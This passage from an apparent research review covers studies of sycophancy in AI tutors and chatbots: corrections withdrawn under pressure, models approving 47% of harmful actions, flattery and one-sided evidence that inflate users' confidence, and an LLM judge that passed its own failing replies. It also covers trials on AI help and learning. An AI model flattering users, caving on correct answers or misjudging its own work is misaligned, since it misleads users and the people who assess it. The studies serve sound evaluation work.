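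| Overall | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The models had almost identical overall rates but failed in different ways. A school whose students are anxious about mistakes would have had reason to prefer Claude, and one whose students like to show off advanced vocabulary might have preferred GPT-5.2. The student's confidence made little difference, except that Claude gave way to advanced terms in 27% of cases when the student sounded unsure, about twice as often as when she sounded more confident.

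A tutor may reasonably defer in some ways, such as by following a teacher's notation or softening a correction for a discouraged student. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception in place. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, advises schools to test tutors for such failures before classroom use, and researchers to report the failure rate for each kind of pressure separately.

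The benchmark measures agreement, so it doesn't replace an audit of praise. To count the corrections a system withdrew under pressure, an assessor also has to score the first reply, because the benchmark scores only the second.

### Rating conversations that have no right answer

Companions and support chatbots rarely comment on work that anyone could grade. An assessor can compare their replies with people's, as Cheng and colleagues did in an audit of 11 models, or ask clinicians to rate them. Another option is *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, in which a rater reads a conversation and scores eight statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. They cover three facets:

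| Facet | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it or questioned its assumptions (the last two count in reverse) |
| Obsequiousness | Whether it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please or tried to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage |

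The researchers narrowed 30 statements to eight using three samples totalling 877 people. In the second and third samples, participants read a conversation with a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and 3.94 on the scale, and the challenging ones 2.70 and 2.92. These differences are very large (d = 2.32 and 1.57), though for excitement alone d was only about 0.5. The eight statements also had good internal consistency, at 0.86 and 0.83 out of a possible 1. A model with three facets fitted the answers better than a model with one, although one measure of fit narrowly missed its usual threshold.

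This validation shows that the scale can distinguish a chatbot built to flatter from one built to disagree. Most products fall between the two, and the studies don't establish how well the scale detects a moderate excess. The total score is also not a measure of praise, because only one of the eight statements mentions flattery, and supporting a sensible viewpoint raises a chatbot's score. An assessor should therefore report the three facets separately.

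The raters were also reading other people's conversations. The more obsequious they found a chatbot, the less they trusted it (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but the person being flattered may not notice.

### How an audit can go wrong

Labelling thousands of comments by hand is slow, so many assessors will want to use an LLM. This can work for simple labels. In the FEEDTYPE study, a Gemini model agreed with the majority of human labellers about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Judging sycophancy is harder. Kasneci and Kasneci also used their two tutor models as judges, and GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies, including 322 that count as failures in the final results. It was also lenient with Claude's replies, so the cause may be a high threshold for failing any reply more than favouritism towards its own.

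The two judges disagreed about 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read these themselves and counted 520 as failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and counted ten of them as failures. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were failures, the true failure rate would be about 23% instead of 14%, although a sample of 98 makes that estimate imprecise.

LLM judges have other biases. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 programming answers, and found that the LLM judge rated its own comments higher than human experts did. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports that when feedback was very detailed or contained arrows and symbols, LLMs rated it higher than the learners who received it did.

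An LLM judge may also form one general impression and apply it to every question. When three LLMs rated 838 conversations on the Social Sycophancy Scale, they separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones more sharply than people had (d between 4.47 and 5.09). But people had rated the two kinds of chatbot only slightly differently on excitement (averages of 3.93 and 3.51 in the second sample), while GPT-4's ratings differed much more (4.92 and 2.76). Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in grading, where the LLMs' separate marks for coverage, reasoning and terminology rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99.

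Human raters can miss overpraise if the scoring criteria don't cover it. Chen and colleagues gave credit for acknowledging the correct parts of an answer and for a suitable conversational tone. Both are reasonable aims, but none of the five criteria concerned undeserved praise, so a flattering comment could score well. An audit needs a separate criterion for undeserved praise.

Tests of a single reply miss anything that develops over a conversation. One "Nice!" is harmless, but a tutor that says it at every step of a ten-step problem praises the student ten times. Assessors should run some complete sessions, including ones in which the student argues with a correction, and count the praise in each.

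Teachers' feedback is an imperfect benchmark for a system's praise. Chen and colleagues found that one teaching assistant often wrote the best comment, but the LLM's comments were better on average than the assistants'. The instructors at the Spanish university offered a suggestion on only 3.3% of the weakest answers, too rarely to serve as a model. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism. A system trained to imitate such teachers could match them in an audit and still be unfair. It is safer to compare the system with several teachers and to check a sample of both the system's and the teachers' praise against a written standard.

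Finally, an audit can count politeness as praise. Zhao and colleagues identified praise partly by the word "correctly", which can also introduce a plain statement of fact. They measured tone with a program that scores comments using a list of positive and negative words. Such a program may count "improve" as positive even in "You need to improve this", and most of the LLMs' comments contained suggestions. The method could therefore account for some of the LLMs' consistently positive tone.

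Human labellers can distinguish praise from politeness and factual feedback if they have clear examples. "Thank you for your answer" is only polite. "You named two of the four causes" is factual feedback. "Excellent grasp of the causes" is praise, and it is inflated if the student named only two of the four.

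## Testing how AI feedback changes users' view of themselves

An audit can show that a tutor overpraises weak essays, but not whether students believe the praise. To find that out, researchers ask people to judge themselves, then compare those judgements with their actual results or with the judgements of people who received different feedback. People may also become overconfident without being praised. For example, a student who hands in a polished essay that an AI partly wrote may credit herself with its quality.

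### Three measures of self-assessment

The simplest measure is the score people think they got minus the score they actually got. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 US adults 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT open beside them. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved using the AI. The average estimate was 16.50 and the average score was 12.98, so they overestimated by:

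16.50 − 12.98 = 3.52 problems

The researchers round this to four. They then ran a larger experiment with 452 people, including a group that did not use ChatGPT, and offered money for accurate estimates.

| Group | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 | 3.52 |
| Larger experiment, with ChatGPT | 17.13 | 13.31 | 3.82 |
| Larger experiment, without ChatGPT | 13.62 | 9.71 | 3.91 |

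An average like this can be small even when individual errors are large. If one student overestimates her mark by 10 and another underestimates his by 10, the average error is zero, although both are badly calibrated. An assessor should therefore also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in each answer. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) describes perfect calibration as being right about 70% of the time when you say you are 70% confident. Fernandes and colleagues used a slider from "unsure" to "certain", which they scored from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones, so people could barely tell which of their answers were right. If you picked one correct and one wrong answer at random from the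 same person, the correct one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The remaining measure is how people rate themselves against others. After the first experiment, participants believed on average that they had done better than 69% of the others, when the true average has to be about 50%. This measure also works for traits with no test score, such as empathy. But it can't identify who is wrong, because some people really are well above average.

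### Working with an AI

Koch argues that people who work with an AI judge themselves by the quality of the joint output, so their confidence grows faster than their understanding. Koch cites two experiments that make this plausible. In one, by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was no longer involved.

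Koch also writes that the gap between self-assessment and performance widens with AI. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, makes a similar claim in the title of its summary of the study by Fernandes and colleagues, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The larger experiment doesn't support this claim. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.60 problems and their estimates of those scores by 3.51, so they overestimated by almost the same amount with ChatGPT as without it.

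The first experiment did suggest greater overestimation with AI, but it had no comparison group of its own. Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study. The larger experiment's comparison is fairer because both groups were in the same study and had the same incentive to be accurate. Its one warning sign is that people with ChatGPT, who made fewer mistakes, were surer of the ones they made. Their confidence in wrong answers averaged 83, compared with 73 for people without ChatGPT.

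The estimates in these experiments are also weak evidence of how people saw their own ability, because participants were judging what they had achieved with ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 59% described relying heavily on it, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would solve about 18 of the 20 problems, but it averaged fewer than 14. Overconfidence in ChatGPT may therefore explain much of participants' apparent overconfidence in themselves.

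The same experiment also measured something closer to self-view by asking participants how many problems they could solve without AI. Their average estimate was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it, so about 40 minutes of working with ChatGPT left it almost unchanged. Both estimates are probably too high, since people in the earlier study solved an average of 9.45 without AI.

Studies of learning have tested this more directly by asking people to predict how well they will do without the AI. In *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, a doctoral thesis from Texas, Ballotti (2026) showed participants a statistics lecture and then gave them practice problems. Some could use an AI throughout, some only after a delay, and some not at all. Those with constant access predicted lower scores on an unaided test than those without AI. Ballotti therefore did not find the overconfidence suggested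 by earlier research, which had found that people may mistake the help they get from hints for their own ability. The participants may still have been poorly calibrated, because constant access also lowered their test scores, and their predictions may have fallen by more or less than their scores did.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how accurately people judged their own performance. In it, 704 people practised with or without an AI and predicted their scores on a final test scored out of six. On average, all five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions among people who had practised without AI and by 0.53 among those who had practised with an ordinary AI. The differences among the groups were not statistically significant, but the results do not rule out a small increase in confidence among AI users.

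For a tutoring product, asking students to predict how they would score without help is more useful than asking them to predict the score of an essay written with the AI, because a student who overestimates the shared essay may be overrating the AI rather than themselves.

### Being told that one is right

Cheng and colleagues studied approval instead of help with a task. They began with an audit of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, using three sets of messages:

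- 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, all by posters whom the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document

For each model, the researchers calculated the share of approvals among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. On the requests for advice, human answers approved 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models' replies sided with 51% of the Reddit posters, compared with 0% for the forum's users, and approved of 47% of the harmful actions.

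Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans", but they probably mean 49 percentage points. An increase of 49% would take the human rate of 39% to 58%, while an increase of 49 points would take it to 88%. The chart for the advice requests labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, a percentage increase from 0% can't be calculated, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. On requests for advice, the models therefore approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

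These rates leave out the many replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Explicit approval of harmful actions therefore made up roughly a tenth of all replies to those statements, not half. The human advice used for comparison came from professional columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, according to an earlier version of the article by Cheng and colleagues, so it doesn't show what an ordinary friend would say.

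The three experiments tested how such approval affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum. They read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, in either a warm or a machine-like tone. The second used the same conflicts with 801 people, some of whom were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

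The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
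| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants' conviction rose by about 25%, and their willingness to repair, such as by apologising or changing their own behaviour, fell by about 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters written after disapproval contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after approval.

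Neither the warmth of the reply nor the label saying who had written it made a significant difference to conviction or willingness to repair, though people trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them. A company therefore can't expect a cooler tone or a notice saying "You are talking to an AI" to solve the problem. The problem may arise because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

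The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. The live chat also measured how certain participants felt, but not whether their certainty was justified. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody outside the conversation judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The imagined conflicts did have a verdict for comparison, and approval moved people away from it.

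### Compliments and one-sided evidence

Approval often comes with arguments and facts that favour the user, and these may matter more than the compliments. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about divisive political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first reported their views on subjects such as gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots made them less so. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

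Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided presentation of facts changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove their enjoyment. If this holds for other products, removing the compliments but leaving the one-sided facts could make a chatbot less enjoyable without making users less overconfident. Users are unlikely to notice the problem themselves, since participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

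Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how one-sided evidence can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Their experiment adapts a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone starts with 2-4-6. Suppose a user can't decide between two rules, "the numbers rise by 2" and "all the numbers are even", and gives each a 50% chance. Suppose also that only one in 50 sets of even numbers rises by 2. The chatbot now shows her 8-10-12. If it picked this at random from the sets that fit the hidden rule, her confidence in "rise by 2" should become:

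(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 98%

But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because she had suggested "rise by 2", it would have shown her a set like this under either rule, so her confidence should stay at 50%. A user who doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its examples will become more certain with each one, without getting closer to the truth.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers, using chatbots running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The real rule was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants proposed a rule, rated how likely it was to be correct from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers. One chatbot chose sets that fitted the participant's rule. Another gave diagnostic feedback, choosing sets that broke the participant's rule but fitted the real one, such as 2-8-14 for someone who had proposed "rise by 2". A third used random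 sets of even numbers, and a fourth had no instructions about how to choose.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the user's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the user's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The effect on confidence is clear. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones, so the confirming chatbot made people surer of a wrong answer. The effect on discovery is less certain, because the difference between the discovery rates of 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant, and the fivefold gap that Batista and Griffiths highlight is between random examples and the chatbot without instructions. More people dropped out of the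 random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group.

A fifth chatbot was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told which numbers to show. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, and their confidence rose no more than that of people who saw confirming examples. So flattery was not necessary for overconfidence here. A tutor could produce the same effect without compliments by testing a student only on cases where her mistaken method works.

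### Advice compared with no advice

The experiments on approval and political views do not show how ordinary, mildly sycophantic advice affects someone who would otherwise have had no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 US adults and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Each participant made ten decisions and first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately, chatted first for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or chatted first with a more sycophantic version.

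The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected it to widen the gap. That would have happened if people had taken the considerations at face value, because those inclined to send the stranger a lot would have sent more and those inclined to send little would have sent less. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations were supportive and the gap was about the same as with no chat, so the extra sycophancy removed the moderating effect but didn't make people more extreme than they would have been on their own.

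On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and also made them more confident, so their extra confidence may have been justified.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some bias from a chatbot and allow for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. The share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on decisions better than its flattery did, which is consistent with what Rathje and colleagues found about one-sided facts.

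Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results on what users like, but they could both be true if people like to hear that they are right only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some sycophancy with more.

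The decisions experiment is good evidence against the idea that any sycophantic advice distorts judgement. It is weaker evidence about self-image, because few people's sense of worth depends on how they divide $3. Conlon and Schwardmann think that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found effects on political attitudes only from chatbots made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable, not from standard models.

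### Praise for one's own work

The research on approval mostly concerns opinions and conduct. Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, studied a situation closer to that of a student with a tutor. They asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a job in social media. The researchers had GPT-4 write harsh criticism of each letter, which the participants received a few days later. About half also received a 50-word summary in which GPT-4 presented the same criticism positively, for example by calling a letter "a promising foundation". Everyone also saw a score of either 4 or 2 out of 5, which the researchers had assigned at random.

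Participants rated how capable they felt of writing such letters (their self-efficacy) before the criticism and again after revising. These ratings fell, and neither the positive summary nor the higher score significantly reduced the drop. The summary did make the feedback seem more positive, with an average rating of 4.74 out of 7, compared with 3.92 without it.

The random score is particularly relevant to inflated praise because a 4 out of 5 had nothing to do with the letter's quality. But the result can't rule out an effect of praise on self-efficacy, since an experiment of this size can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger. The praise also came with at least 150 words of harsh criticism, which could have weakened its effect, while a flattering tutor might offer very little criticism.

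An experiment could separate the effects of praise and help by varying both. For example, 800 students could practise essay writing with an AI that helps half of them write and only comments on the other half's essays. Within each half, students would randomly receive either accurate or inflated praise. All the students would then predict their marks on an exam without AI, and take it. If inflated praise causes overconfidence, students who received it should overestimate their marks by more, whether or not the AI helped them write. If polished output is the cause, students who had help should overestimate by more, whichever praise they received. Each comparison would have 400 students per group, enough to detect a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 80% of the time. If the practice lasted a whole term, the experiment could also show whether students learn to discount the praise.

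## Testing learners' persistence and performance without the AI

Overconfident students may still be learning, so an assessor also has to find out what they can do on their own. In the standard test, some students practise with the AI and others without it. Researchers then remove the AI, give everyone the same problems, and record how many each student solves and skips. Ideally they also record how long each student works before giving up, because a student who struggles for ten minutes and one who moves on after five seconds are both counted as skipping the problem.

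Practice scores can't replace a test taken without the AI. If a tutor gives the answer to anyone who types "answer?", a student who has learned nothing can get full marks on the practice problems.

### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such tests, run online with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, 354 people received 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so it could supply the right answer at once. The sidebar then vanished without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. They knew that their pay didn't depend on their answers and that wrong answers carried no penalty,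 so the researchers treated skipping as a decision not to try.

This first experiment had a flaw. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. The remaining control group was therefore probably better at fractions from the start than the AI group.

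The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost theirs. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text in that time.

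The table shows what participants did with the three final problems, after exclusions.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The corrected experiment is the most reliable and found the smallest effects. People who had used the AI solved fewer problems without it (d = 0.20), or about one fewer correct answer for every six people. The difference in skips (d = 0.10) was not statistically significant. The reading experiment found a significant difference in skips (d = 0.42), but with only 168 people left in the analysis, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.72. The evidence that AI help lowered unaided scores is therefore stronger than the evidence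 that it made people give up.

In the corrected experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm is concentrated among people who take answers, but they caution that this comparison may not show cause and effect. For example, the people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had any help. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so.

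The researchers offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder. They may also miss the experience of struggling and succeeding, and so never learn what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation. The lower scores could simply reflect that people who copied answers had practised fewer fractions. Some participants may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool, whereas the control group lost only a sidebar that mattered little to them.

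A 15-minute online task can show that answers on demand are enough to lower performance a few minutes later, but not whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over a school year. These participants earned about $3 and had no reason to learn fractions, while a pupil has exams to pass and a teacher who may notice when she stops trying. But the pupil may also use AI for hundreds of hours.

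### Maths lessons with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in a school. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

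Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the US business school where several of the researchers work, gives the results relative to the control group:

| Group | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Judged on practice scores alone, both products looked worth buying, but the exam results didn't support buying either. GPT Tutor's guardrails prevented the harm that GPT Base did, but the large improvement in practice didn't carry over to the exam. The trial can't show which guardrail mattered, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the teachers' input and its use of hints.

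### Why students over-use help

Four lessons are too few to show how students' habits change. For their next study, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Stefanos Poulidis followed more than 200 chess club students for three months. The students trained on a platform built for the study, against a chess engine matched to their level. The software gave every student automatic tips at critical moments, and one of the two groups could also ask for help at any time, including a "move reveal" that showed the best next move.

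Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who received only automatic AI tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30%. A gap remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks after training ended. Both groups received AI tips, so the study can't show how either approach compares with training without AI.

The students with the button used it sparingly at first, but by the end of the three months they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies in the kitchen cabinet. The students knew that using it so often was bad for them. One said in an interview, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

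The comparison fits the students' incentives. The button gives a student in a difficult position immediate relief, while the harm from one click is tiny and appears months later, when she plays a person. Each click can therefore seem harmless even if she understands what hundreds of them will do. The platform also ranked students by engagement and performance on a leaderboard (shown in the study's *Research platform overview*), which may have given them another reason to want a good result now.

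Resisting the button may also harm learners. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can choose a short project with an immediate reward or a long one with a larger reward later. AI raises her chance of success while she has little skill, but prevents her from learning by doing. Because resisting temptation takes effortful self-control in this model, AI can leave her worse off even if she never uses it. Some chess students with the button did say that training had become less enjoyable, and one complained, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." In some cases, however, the model predicts that AI will lead the researcher to acquire more skill.

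Strong chess players also asked for too much help, and students who played for the love of chess showed only somewhat more restraint. The students already believed that over-use harms learning, so a warning about it is unlikely to be enough.

### A trial of 30 instructors in Maryland

The University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant before offering it to the whole campus. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials that each instructor selected. The researchers randomised instructors rather than students. They grouped the 30 instructors by identical or similar courses, and 15 added the assistant to their classes, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026).

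In sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

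These effects would be alarming if the assistant had caused them, but hardly anyone used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect across all courses came from these users, their grades must have fallen by:

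0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 standard deviations

A drop that large would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, in many cases after one conversation with a chatbot. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades.

Both are possible. An official assistant might have encouraged students to use other chatbots more, and its logs would not have recorded that. But the trial compares only 15 instructors with 15 others. Instructors set the quizzes and award the grades, so if one group included a few strict graders or a few instructors who made little use of the online platform, that could produce a difference unrelated to AI. Final grades also usually include work done at home, where students in either group could have used any chatbot, so they don't reliably measure unaided performance.

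In any case, the trial provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, who requested and co-wrote the study, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). The university has put the wider launch on hold.

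### A German trial in which tutoring helped

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that access to an AI tutor improved students' scores on a test they took without it. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 students had 25 minutes to prepare for a test on a short excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third gained access to the tutor after ten minutes of reading. The students then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

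The researchers supervised the test closely and excluded two students who had kept the tutor or the text open in the background. This form of cheating is much harder to catch online.

Students with any access to the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without it. Full access raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations, while delayed access, which followed a period of reading, raised them by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that reading first would help, but the estimated gain was smaller with delayed access. The difference between the two kinds of access narrowly missed statistical significance.

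The study's title claims more about reading than the data support. Students with full access read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question to the tutor, and those with delayed access read for 11.2 minutes. The study didn't measure reading after that point, and the control group could do nothing but read for all 25 minutes. Still, most students didn't abandon the text straight away, and any reading they gave up didn't lower their average score.

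The trial can't say anything about persistence, because nobody could skip a stage or leave early.

### Why the results differ

The trials gave students different kinds of help. GPT-5 could solve the fractions, GPT Base could solve the maths problems and the chess software could choose the move, so each could do the exercise that was supposed to teach the student. The Berlin students had to understand a text, which the tutor could help with by explaining it but could not do for them. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), a randomised trial with college students, a purpose-built AI tutor produced better results than an active-learning class taught by people.

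Designers can be more confident about limiting answers than about limiting access. Controlled help worked better in chess, where the software withheld the answer but still gave tips when they were most useful. Delayed help seemed to work worse in Berlin, where students got no help for the first ten minutes, even if they were stuck on the first page. When access began, they sent a burst of questions, which the researchers think disrupted their learning. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a much shorter delay, with students waiting 30 seconds for a hint.

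Stakes may explain part of the difference. The Berlin students knew they would be tested without AI and paid for correct answers, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn. The people solving fractions had no such reason and didn't know the AI would be taken away. But stakes may not protect students for long. The chess students also had a goal beyond the training and began with restraint. A 25-minute session could have ended before bad habits formed.

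Some longer-term evidence points to growing harm, but it comes from a weaker study design. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of about 26,000 school students that compared their results before and after they started using AI. Six months after they started, homework scores had risen by 18% and closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam results eventually fell by 18 to 24%, with the full decline taking about two years to appear. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, and it relied on their own reports of when they started. If students turn to AI when they start to struggle, their results might have fallen anyway.

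In Berlin, the gains were concentrated among students who knew less at the start and among those who said they rarely procrastinated. Students who disliked being bored gained nothing on average. Fischer and colleagues treat these patterns as only suggestive because the subgroups were small. The patterns would still be a concern for a school that hoped to give a tutor to pupils who find it hard to concentrate.

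A single trial is therefore a poor guide to a different product or class. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 studies of AI in education that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March 2026, but still called the evidence sparse.

### Encouragement separated from help

All these trials varied how much help students received or when, but none varied praise, so they can't show whether inflated praise makes students give up or learn less. At Maryland, students asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7% of requests, so the assistant had few occasions to praise them. A tutor whose praise was accurate could still harm learning by giving away answers.

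An experiment by Jiaqi Yin and colleagues in China comes closer to testing encouragement. Petrova (2025), in *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning*, describes how 93 college students learned about the heart and blood vessels from a chatbot in 15 short modules. After each one, they rated their own understanding and received one of three kinds of feedback:

- Emotional feedback encouraged them. Students who said they had understood might read "Great! I believe you will do better in the future learning", and those who were struggling read that difficulty is normal at first.
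- Reflective feedback asked questions such as "What is the most challenging part?"
- Neutral feedback always suggested a short break before continuing.

Students in the emotional and reflective groups later remembered more facts than those in the neutral group. The reflective group did best at applying its knowledge to new problems and judged most accurately which of its answers were correct.

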